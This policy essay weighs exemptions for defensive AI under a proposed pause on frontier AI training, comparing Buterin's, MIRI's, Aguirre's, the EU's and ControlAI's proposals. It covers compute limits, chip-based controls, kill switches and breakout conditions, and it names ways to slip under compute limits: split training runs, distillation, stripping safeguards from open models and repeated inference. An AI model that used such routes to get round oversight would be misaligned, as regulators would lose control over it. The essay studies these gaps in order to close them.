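Defenders have a much clearer need for AI above the threshold when attackers have it. Attackers would soon have it under a national pause, and they might later have it under a global one if a secret project succeeded. Defenders might also need an ability that no existing model has, such as designing a particular vaccine. In both cases the exemption has to cover new training runs. Where attackers and defenders both rely on old models, it may be enough to let defenders retrain and run the models they already have.

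### Buterin's pause without exemptions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up defence and would also consider a pause. His approach, which he calls d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", is to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones without handing control to a central authority. Buterin (2025) illustrates this in *d/acc* with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the new virus, open instructions let any modern medical facility make a vaccine, and air filters slow the spread. The outbreak ends in two months because about 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

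Almost none of that obviously needs a frontier model. The AI in the story is a personal assistant that runs locally and picks restaurants with clean air. If biodefence looks like this, a pause on frontier training would barely slow it, though AI might speed up the vaccine design.

Buterin wrote the essay partly to answer a criticism from AI safety researchers. They said good defences might be enough if very powerful AI were fifty years away, but if it is only a few years away, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. He prefers legal liability, possibly extending to anyone whose equipment an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. That would give owners of computers and biological laboratories a strong reason to secure them.

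If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each sign an authorisation every week. The same signatures would authorise every machine, so withholding one would stop them all. There would be no practical way to keep a vaccine laboratory's machines running while the rest were switched off.

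This rules out an exemption for particular defenders. It also takes away much of what advocates of a milder pause promise defenders, because the same hardware trains new models and runs old ones. A security team that relied on an existing model in a data centre would probably lose it on the day of the cut, unless it could move to whatever compute remained. Consumer hardware would keep working, so a small model on a laptop would still run, but a large patching system might stop working.

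Buterin wants no exceptions because he thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence ever causes a disaster, and that any safety rule a government passes will by default exempt its own military and the companies close to it. An exemption for "defence" could easily end up covering them. His design makes exceptions harder to grant, at least for machines that contain the chip. He also expects people to use the time well, since he thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. But those working hardest on defence would have only a fraction of their computers.

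### What an exemption could cost the pause

Some advocates of a pause expect exemptions to destroy it. Manheim compares AI with biological weapons. He says nobody lets bad actors build those on the theory that good biotechnology will beat bad, and society can't let companies build dangerous AI and claim that "good AI will defend against it". He would allow systems that reasonably demonstrate low risk, so defensive AI could qualify, but he objects to letting a protective purpose excuse a dangerous system.

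Belrose, who opposes a pause, expects legal laboratories to exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that use them more efficiently. A defensive exemption would give them another, more respectable loophole. Carlsmith thinks a pause is less likely to be adopted if it has no plan for benign uses. But he concedes that a partial stop may be too complicated at first, and that a complete stop could still be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough.

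Carlsmith also suggests a way to weigh the risks of waiting against the benefits. He assumes that, AI aside, the world faces a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Even if safe superintelligence would remove that risk completely, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the aim is to protect people alive now, each of whom has on average about a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year, the delay must lower the risk by more, which Carlsmith puts somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks a pause could easily do this for at least the first few years. He adds that the case for delay gets stronger if people use less advanced AI to reduce the other risks during it, and weaker if those risks grow.

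He does not apply this to exemptions, but it extends to them easily. Suppose that weak biological defences would raise the yearly risk of catastrophe during a pause from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that a defensive exemption would prevent the whole increase of 0.2 percentage points. If the pause lowers the yearly risk from misaligned AI by one point, the exemption is worth having only if it undoes less than a fifth of that reduction. If risks other than misaligned AI stay at 0.1%, even a perfect defence can remove no more than 0.1 points, so the exemption must undo less than a tenth. I made up the 0.3% and the one point, and nobody has measured either.

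This kind of calculation leaves out most of what cyber defenders worry about. A ransomware attack that closes a hospital for a week can kill people, but it does not threaten the species. The case for a cyber exemption therefore rests largely on harm short of extinction. A government has good reason to prevent such harm, but has to weigh it separately against the risk of losing control of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because they think nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. But they list making AI widely available for defence among the measures that would help if AI is a normal technology and might make a superintelligent system harder to control. People who share their view of AI would see little danger in a defensive exemption, but they probably see no need for a pause either. People who want a pause because they fear losing control have much more reason to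 worry about what the exemption would allow.

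## Drawing the line by compute

A limit on training compute exempts every system below it, whatever its purpose. Officials don't have to judge whether a patching tool is really defensive or a protein model really narrow, so companies have less to argue about. That should appeal to people who expect exemptions to ruin a pause. The drawback is that the amount of compute used to train a system doesn't show what the system is for.

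### Why compute is easy to check

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute before training begins, from two numbers it has to choose anyway:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word or, in a genome model, one letter of DNA. The chips need about two operations per parameter to process a token, one to multiply and one to add. They need about four more to calculate how each parameter should change. *C3P* (2026), a paper on AI models of bacterial gene regulation, applies this rule of thumb to genome models.

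The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion letters, which took about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. This method is approximate, and many recent language models use only some of their parameters on each token, in which case only those parameters count in the calculation.

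Inspectors can check the estimate against the hardware. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software crosses borders easily, but one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips.

Large training runs also need many chips working together. NVIDIA reports that the largest Evo 2 model trained on 2,048 H100s. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. At the speed they assume, training the same model on sixteen chips would take about four and a half years.

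Aguirre would also build checks into the chips. A chip could perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until it received new permission. It could also help produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model. Because the licences would go to particular users, a government could keep a vaccine laboratory running while cutting off other users. Buterin's weekly signatures would not allow this, because they authorise either every machine or none.

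Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over what qualitative terms mean. Kilotons measure the explosion itself, but Aguirre concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

### MIRI's two drafts

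MIRI's researchers have written two texts that draw the line by compute. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published on 18 November 2025 and later revised. Both contain the same three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that already exists.
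- Developers must report a training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. Smaller runs need no report and no permission.

Scher and colleagues set the main limit slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025. They expect models trained under the limit with the algorithms of that time to be safe, and they want a margin in case algorithms improve. Both texts describe their numbers as guesses.

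The texts differ mainly in who decides, and in how they treat research.

| | The book's treaty | The agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China, at least at first |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved if the new agency does not reply within 30 days, though it may extend the deadline | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
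| Exemptions | Two-thirds vote of the council | A technical body decides; either country can veto |
| Research on narrow applications | No express permission | Permitted and encouraged |
| Running existing models | Permitted by implication, where inspectors can verify how people use the chips | Permitted, on the same condition |

A security company could still retrain its tools under either text's strict limits. With 10²² FLOP, it could retrain a 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens of new attack data without telling anyone. With approval, it could use ten times as much compute. The congressional bill sets a much looser limit on new models but would forbid retraining a covered model in this way.

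Attackers could also work below the compute limit. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model would probably take far less than 10²² FLOP, and Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. Both MIRI texts also apply their limits to each run separately. On its face, that would let a developer retrain a model ten times, using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each time, and report nothing. An annex could close that gap by adding up the compute from all runs on one model.

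The training limits don't apply to existing models, but the rules on chips can still affect them. If inspectors cannot be sure what the chips in a large data centre are doing, both texts require the operator to switch them off, though clusters of up to sixteen H100s would stay on. A hospital whose security software runs in a data centre that is switched off would lose that software, even if it was ten years old and harmless.

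The research rules in the book's treaty restrict any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. They also restrict research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A biology laboratory might find a more efficient way to train models on long stretches of DNA and then discover that the method also works for chatbots, which would bring its research under these rules.

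The agreement restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It explicitly permits work on medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Cyber defence is not listed. It could count as one of the "other specialized applications" the agreement also permits, but only if the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. A team that trained a model to analyse unfamiliar programs better might struggle to meet that condition.

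A successor to Evo 2 could be permitted as research under one article of the agreement and still be prohibited under another for exceeding the limit on training, because permission to do research does not raise that limit. Its developers would then need an exemption.

### The exemption clause

Article IV of the book's treaty is the source of the agreement's exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General deems safe. Under the treaty, the Executive Council grants exemptions by a two-thirds vote. An exemption allows runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and may also create a presumption that the agency will approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

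Scher and colleagues replaced the treaty council's vote with a decision by the technical body, which either the United States or China can veto. This makes an exemption quicker to grant but easier to block. When all fifteen council members vote, ten must agree, so no single country can block an exemption. Even the five permanent members of the Security Council, voting together, would be one vote short of blocking it.

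Neither version names cyber defence. "Safety evaluations" might cover a test of whether a new model can break into a hospital, but probably not the product that keeps the hospital's network patched. The Director-General could add cyber defence, but would first have to find that a system is safe even though it writes working attacks to test its repairs. Some governments on the council may also oppose the addition, because their intelligence services exploit flaws in other countries' software that such a system would fix.

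Disease defence is more likely to qualify, because a vaccine is fairly clearly medical technology. But the clause does not require a medical system to be narrow, so a general model for doctors could qualify if the Director-General deemed it safe. MIRI's summary describes the exempt runs as being for "narrow safety or medical purposes", which is a tighter rule than the one in the text. Adding "narrow" to the clause and defining it would help.

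### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre proposes a much higher limit on training, 10²⁷ FLOP, and a second limit on how fast a system runs, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Nobody had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP when he published the essay in March 2025. He intends the caps as a backstop against superintelligence and would manage less powerful systems through legal liability and risk tiers.

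Below the caps, companies would still have to report models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers were not at fault. A developer could avoid that rule by showing that its system's compute was below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. Credible estimates would be enough, whereas a developer who claimed that a system was narrow would have to argue this in a safety case, a documented argument that the system's risk is acceptably low.

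Aguirre counts compute more strictly than MIRI does. He counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, including preparing its data and training any other AI that supplied the data. He stops counting only where a person has significantly changed the input. A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes the original model's compute as well as the fine-tuning, so a developer can't lower the total by splitting the work into small runs. The total for a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, includes the larger model's compute as well as its own.

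The small models in *C3P* show how much the counting method can matter. They learn partly from data produced by an older protein model, ESM2, and *C3P* counts the 8.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP needed to run ESM2. Aguirre would also count the compute used to train ESM2.

His rule could give odd results for narrow medical tools. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to read its old radiology reports and label the scans, then trains a small cancer classifier on those labels. The classifier inherits all the frontier model's compute, which is perhaps a million or more times its own. If a radiologist substantially corrects the labels, the classifier may not inherit that compute. The classifier would be legal as long as the frontier model was under the cap, and the hospital could avoid strict liability by showing that the classifier is narrow. But the hospital might have to report the classifier as a system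 above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The six test systems

Cancer classifiers vary in how much compute they take to train. The classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, which would need approval under PauseAI's example of a size limit, would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train on 100 million images, if each image were cut into 256 patches that serve as tokens. Sixteen H100s could do that in about four hours. Neither MIRI text would require the hospital to get permission.

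AlphaFold is similarly small. Aguirre says it used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model estimated to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so AlphaFold took somewhat more than 10²⁰ FLOP. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, AlphaFold remains below every limit here.

The table compares each system's own training compute with MIRI's main limit, the 10²⁵ threshold that PauseAI and the congressional bill use, and Aguirre's cap. It leaves out PauseAI's other conditions and any compute inherited from another model.

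| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer classifier (example above) | About 2 × 10²⁰ | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AlphaFold | Somewhat above 10²⁰ | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Evo 2, smaller version | About 1 × 10²³ | Exempt from the ban, but needs approval | Exempt | Exempt |
| Evo 2, larger version | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Stopped | Exempt | Exempt |
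| Automated patching system | That of the model inside it | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Frontier model for vetted defenders | Above 10²⁵ | Stopped | Stopped | Exempt in March 2025; newer models may exceed it |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10²⁴ | Stopped | Exempt | Exempt |

A compute threshold works well for the easy cases. It exempts the cancer classifier and AlphaFold by such a wide margin that errors in the compute estimates hardly matter, and nobody has to define "narrow" or "medical".

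The large biology model, Evo 2, is a harder case because its training compute is close to that of mid-sized general models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that can reason through problems in many fields, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice the figure for Evo 2. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* describes Evo 2 as similar in scale to the most powerful language models. That may be fair for the amount of data, but GPT-4 had used more than four times as much compute two years earlier.

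A training compute limit of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exempt Evo 2 and stop both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but only by coincidence, because the next biology model may use more compute and many general models use less. A drafter who wants to exempt large biology models has to either exempt general models trained at the same scale or separate the two by something other than compute.

For the patching system, the result depends on which model its developers chose. A new system built on gpt-oss-120B could go ahead under any of the three limits, because the model already exists and the developers would only be adding to it. If the system needed a new model as good as the current frontier, MIRI's limit would forbid it and Aguirre's might allow it. If Aguirre's limit did allow it, it would also allow the same model to people who wanted to attack. The frontier model for vetted defenders raises the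 same problem, because vetting users doesn't change the FLOP count.

### A lower limit for biology

Drafters can also use compute thresholds to regulate narrow models in a given field more strictly instead of exempting them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The order required only reports and did not ban any models, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

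The larger Evo 2 is about 22 times over that threshold. The smaller version is almost exactly at it, at 1.008 × 10²³ by the rule of thumb, so the developers' duty to report it could have depended on how they rounded the number of parameters. Both are far below 10²⁶, so a general model trained with the same compute would not have needed a report.

The difference makes sense because a small model trained with little compute may still be able to help somebody design a dangerous virus. Aguirre makes a similar exception in his scheme, writing that an expert virology system should probably face more scrutiny even if it is narrow and cannot act on its own. Stricter treatment of such systems protects against a danger that a single limit for all AI would miss, but it also creates more paperwork for people who design vaccines.

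A lower compute limit for biology also requires some of the judgement that compute was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to decide whether a model trained "mainly" on biological data. A developer could mix in enough ordinary text to keep the biological share under half. A FLOP count also would not distinguish a biology model built cautiously from one built recklessly. According to NVIDIA, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data as a safety measure. Replacing other DNA with the same amount of DNA from those viruses would not have changed the count.

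### Better algorithms

Even a well-chosen limit gets weaker with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Carlsmith uses an estimate that it halves every eight months, which is nearly the same rate. If this trend continued through a pause, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would weaken as follows.

| Years after the limit is set | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches an earlier run of | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
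|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

One year after a 10²⁴ FLOP training limit began, algorithmic progress could let a developer legally train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3, which the limit was meant to exclude. After four years, sixteen unmonitored H100s could train in nine days a model that would have needed the full 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

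This is why both MIRI texts restrict research as well as training. They also let the Director-General lower the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Aguirre would also let an international agency lower his caps. He warns that better algorithms might eventually make compute largely irrelevant, and that regulators would then need rules based on risk or capability.

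Lowering the limit also restricts narrow AI. A limit that fell threefold each year would drop below the compute used to train the smaller Evo 2 in a little over two years, although biologists would probably need less compute by then to train a model of the same quality. If the limit stays fixed, defenders can legally train better tools each year. Attackers can too, though some would have ignored the limit anyway.

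### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer transfer some of a large model's ability to a small one. Suppose a developer uses an existing frontier model to write 200 billion tokens of worked solutions to programming problems, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. This training takes 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the level at which MIRI's texts require a report. The frontier model's training, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, does not count towards the total, because neither text treats running a model as training.

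Under the agreement, the technical body could keep distillation off its list of approved techniques, but that list applies only above 10²² FLOP, so it would not affect this example. Aguirre's accounting does cover it, because the large model's compute would count toward the small one's, and the small model's developer would have to report it.

Aguirre's rule is harder to enforce than a plain limit on training runs. An inspector can count chips, but text copied from a frontier model looks much like any other text, and a developer could fail to mention where it came from. The web is also full of chatbot-written text, and a strict reading of the rule could add those chatbots' compute to the total for any model trained on that text. Aguirre wants chips to provide cryptographic proof of a model's training data. This would help with honest developers and large data centres, but less with a small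 cluster of older chips.

A defender may have a good reason to distil a model into a smaller one. For example, a clinic with no data centre could run a small patching tool on its own machines, so that patient data never leaves the building. A criminal could want the same small model because they wouldn't have to send suspicious requests to a company that might be watching for them.

### More compute at run time

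People can also get better results from a finished model by running it for longer on a task or having it make more attempts, and no limit on training prevents this. Suppose a weak model finds a certain software flaw in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. It would have a 63% chance of finding the flaw in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

It also doesn't take many chips. If a model uses 100 billion parameters on each token, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s at half their maximum speed could in theory make more than 30,000 such attempts a day, though fewer in practice because chips also spend time moving data. Aguirre's cap on running speed, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would hardly matter here, since it would allow up to 5,000 attempts every second.

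Repeated attempts help most when a quick test can identify the successes. A program can run a suspected attack and immediately detect whether it works, but a biologist with a thousand candidate proteins must still test them in a laboratory, which takes time, money and materials. More compute at run time is therefore likely to make a limit on training compute less effective faster in cybersecurity than in biology.

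Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They see early signs that AI may be depending less on huge training runs, and cite OpenAI's o-series models, which gain ability by using more compute when they answer. They think their agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it fail.

How much this matters for defence depends on whether small models, given enough attempts, find the same flaws as frontier models. If they do, a compute limit does little to hinder defenders or to stop attackers. If small models can't find some flaws however often they try, the limit prevents both sides from finding those flaws for a time. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far Chinese models lag on cyber tasks does not settle this question, because it compares leading models with each other. A better test would be to give a frontier model and a model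 trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP the same programs and the same amount of computing time, then count the flaws that only the frontier model found.

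## Drawing the line by generality

A compute limit can't reliably separate Evo 2, which handles only DNA, from DeepSeek-R1, which can answer tax questions and write programs. An exemption for narrow systems would easily separate them if drafters could agree on a definition of "narrow".

### Three meanings of "narrow"

PauseAI doesn't define "narrow", and people who do define it mean different things. A system can be narrow in the tasks its developers trained it for, the tasks it can do, or the tasks a company sells it for.

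Training seems the easiest of these to check, since an inspector can read the code and sample the data. But a language model's basic training is a single task, predicting the next piece of text. Aguirre notes that some people therefore call language models narrow, which he thinks is misleading because predicting text well takes many different abilities. For example, being able to follow a proof helps in predicting its last line. A definition based on training therefore has to cover the data as well as the task. A model trained only on radiology reports might count as narrow, while one trained on the whole web would not.

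A system's abilities matter more for safety than its training, but they are harder to establish because an inspector has to look for ones that nobody intended. Aguirre's main definition of narrow AI covers both. He writes that it is deliberately trained for a particular task or small set of tasks, has a narrow scope and needs retraining for anything new. He also compares it to ordinary software, whose range of behaviour people can predict even when they can't predict the results. For example, a chess program may find a move no human would have found, but it will only play chess.

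The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A definition based on what a system is sold for would be nearly useless, because a company can quickly rename its chatbot "radiology assistant".

A cancer classifier is narrow under all three definitions, but a patching product built on a general model is narrow under some of them and not others. The company sells the product for one job, and the product's last round of training may have been for that job alone, but it might still write a good phishing email if asked.

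### Aguirre's three properties and five tiers

Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so he sets a test for each rather than relying on generality alone.

- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots pass this test. GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.
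- **Generality** is strong if a system has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 passes, as does MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators do not.
- **Intelligence** is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 pass. GPT-4 and Siri do not.

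The number of strong properties determines a system's risk tier, and the tier determines the developer's duties.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
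| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get approval for a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove and robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Exceeds either of Aguirre's compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These tiers are a system of regulation, not a list of exemptions, because only RT-4 is forbidden outright. But the drafter of a pause could easily turn them into exemptions, for instance by letting RT-0 and RT-1 continue and stopping everything else.

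AlphaFold and GPT-4 are an odd pair in RT-1, since AlphaFold qualifies through skill and GPT-4 through breadth. This fits Aguirre's theory that either property is fairly manageable without the others, but the two systems would worry different people for different reasons.

The test for generality needs to specify whether an inspector should classify a learning method or each system trained with it. Aguirre calls DeepMind's MuZero general, presumably because it learned Go, chess and many video games without being told the rules. He calls AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system that plays Go, narrow. But DeepMind trained a separate copy of MuZero for each game, so the learning method was general while each trained copy played only one game.

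### Liability for weak and narrow systems

Aguirre also uses the three properties to decide who pays when AI causes harm. By default, the developers and operators of a highly general, capable and autonomous system would face strict liability. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could pursue any of the companies involved and leave them to divide the damages among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

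A developer can return to ordinary, fault-based liability through a safe harbour. Two of these depend on what the system can do:

- A **weak** system performs, roughly, below human expert level at the tasks for which it is intended.
- A **narrow** system has "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" that it is specifically designed and trained for.

Either is enough, and so is being passive, which is a criterion about autonomy. The developer makes the claim in a safety case, and a government agency or an auditor credentialed by the agency must approve it.

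The definition of "weak" has a loophole, because the developer decides what the system is intended for. Suppose a company sells a model as an assistant for nurses, and the model is worse than an expert nurse at nursing tasks but better than most professionals at finding software flaws. Under a literal reading of the definition, the model is weak. Aguirre's test for strong intelligence is instead based on the tasks a model does best, and the safe harbour could use the same approach.

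The definition of "narrow" is better, because it refers to design and training and because the word "fixed" suggests that the system can't pick up other tasks. It would cover a self-driving car, which Aguirre would leave under the existing rules for cars, with no added liability.

A safe harbour can work with a vaguer definition than an exemption from a pause can. If an auditor wrongly accepts a system as narrow, a court can still order compensation when the developer is at fault. But when an inspector wrongly exempts a system from a pause, training goes ahead and may produce the model the pause was meant to prevent.

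### The European Commission's test

The AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which models qualify. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines' criteria are training compute above 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, as text or audio, or to generate images or video from text.

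The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP in a working paper and then raised it to 10²³. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts examined eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The final threshold is near the bottom of that range and far below any limit that MIRI or Aguirre would place on new models.

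Compute and output are only indications that a model is general-purpose. Under the guidelines, it also matters whether the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. A model below the compute figure may still count as general-purpose, and one above it may not, depending on whether it shows "significant generality". The guidelines do not define that phrase, but they give examples of models that probably fall outside the rules, such as a weather model.

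A weather model can use a great deal of compute and still do only one job, so it should be exempt if the line is drawn by generality. So should a large speech transcription system. It produces text, so with enough compute it would meet both indications of generality, but it can do little besides transcribe.

The output test can separate Evo 2 from language models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whereas a compute limit could not. The larger Evo 2 is well over the Commission's compute figure, but it generates DNA, so it would fall outside the test as long as an official accepted that a string of the letters A, C, G and T is not text in the relevant sense. MuZero would also fall outside because it produces moves in a game, although Aguirre calls it general.

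The test has two drawbacks for a pause. It does not measure danger, because a model can design a lethal virus without generating any English. It also counts against cyber defence, where a useful tool has to explain its repair to the person who must approve it. The Commission wanted to determine which companies must give regulators documentation, so a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork, whereas the same mistake under a pause could leave a hospital without its security tool.

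### Showing what a system cannot do

The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 as a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder describes the threat as AI that is smarter than humans "across a general range of tasks". Generality is therefore central to what ControlAI wants to stop.

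The plan sets four safety conditions, which starship006 (2024), a blogger who thinks them fairly costly, lists as follows:

- no AI that improves other AI;
- no AI capable of breaking out of its environment;
- no unbounded AI;
- a limit on general intelligence, so that no system reaches superhuman level at general tasks.

To satisfy the condition on unbounded AI, a developer has to show some limit to what a system can do. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify that a system is safe, calls this an inability argument. According to the report, earlier proposals were vague about the evidence needed. One was a Californian bill that would have required a determination that "excludes hazardous capabilities" without explaining how to make one.

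An inability argument is easy to make for some systems. A cancer classifier returns one number between 0 and 1, so it can't write a computer virus, however complex its internal processing is. Neither can AlphaFold, which returns the positions of atoms. Inspectors could check these limits by examining a system's design, without running thousands of tests.

The argument gets weaker as the output gets more flexible. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, which can't directly attack a computer but can encode part of a pathogen as well as a vaccine component. The patching system writes code, and code can do almost anything a computer can do. Its developer would have to rely on tests, which might miss a harmful ability that a later user could bring out with a better prompt or a little retraining.

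The limit on general intelligence raises a similar problem, because limiting general intelligence requires measuring it. *A Narrow Path* leaves building "a robust science and metrology of intelligence" to its last phase, once a stable international system is in place, so its early rules would have to use cruder measures.

ControlAI's condition on AI that improves AI could also cover narrow systems. In the discussion after the plan was announced, its defenders said the condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than coded by a person. A commenter suggested that this covers nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. It would also cover a cancer classifier. A hospital that used a frontier model to label scans and then trained a classifier on those labels might therefore break the rule, even though the classifier could only read scans.

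### The six test systems in Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre places only AlphaFold himself. His tests suggest the following tiers for all six.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer classifier | Weak; a doctor decides | Weak | Strong if it matches a specialist | RT-1, or RT-0 if it is worse than a specialist |
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| ESM3 and Evo 2 | Weak | Arguable | Strong | RT-1 or RT-2 |
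| Automated patching system | Strong; it finds, tests and repairs without help | Weak as a product, strong if the general model inside it counts | Strong if it matches professionals | RT-2 or RT-3 |
| Frontier model for vetted defenders | Strong; users can easily set it to work on long tasks | Strong | Strong | RT-3, or RT-4 above a compute cap |
| gpt-oss-120B | Strong; anyone can connect it to software that acts | Strong | Borderline | RT-2 or RT-3 |

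ESM3 and Evo 2 are hard to place because they meet part of the test for generality. Evo 2's developers trained it to predict DNA, but it can also estimate the effects of mutations without specific training. But Aguirre says image generators are not general, even though they can draw almost anything. By analogy, a model that can write almost any DNA sequence is not general either, so RT-1 seems the better fit.

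A pause that let RT-0 and RT-1 continue would favour biological defence over cyber defence. Biologists would keep AlphaFold and probably Evo 2, and could train successors to them. Cyber defenders would get no new versions of the patching system, even if its developers could make it perfectly narrow, because it is both autonomous and skilled. Requiring a person to approve each step might move it down a tier, but would also slow down patching.

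Letting RT-2 continue as well would save a narrow patching system. It might also allow new models like gpt-oss-120B, which any attacker could download.

### A narrow system with one dangerous skill

Suppose a laboratory trains a system whose only skill is redesigning viruses to escape existing vaccines, and it acts only when a scientist asks. The system is strong in intelligence but weak in generality and autonomy, so it belongs in RT-1 alongside AlphaFold and GPT-4.

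The laboratory would therefore have no duties before training, not even to tell the government about the system. National authorities might demand a safety case before deployment, depending on the system's risk and use, but someone could steal the model before then. The laboratory could also claim the narrow safe harbour, which would require a victim to prove that the laboratory was at fault.

Aguirre's exception for expert virology systems would probably put this system in a higher tier. In RT-2, the laboratory would have to register before training and pass independent audits before deployment. But the exception adds a fourth criterion, the danger of the subject, and Aguirre doesn't say which other subjects should be treated the same way or who would choose them. The exception also applies only to the tiers, so the safe harbour would need a separate one.

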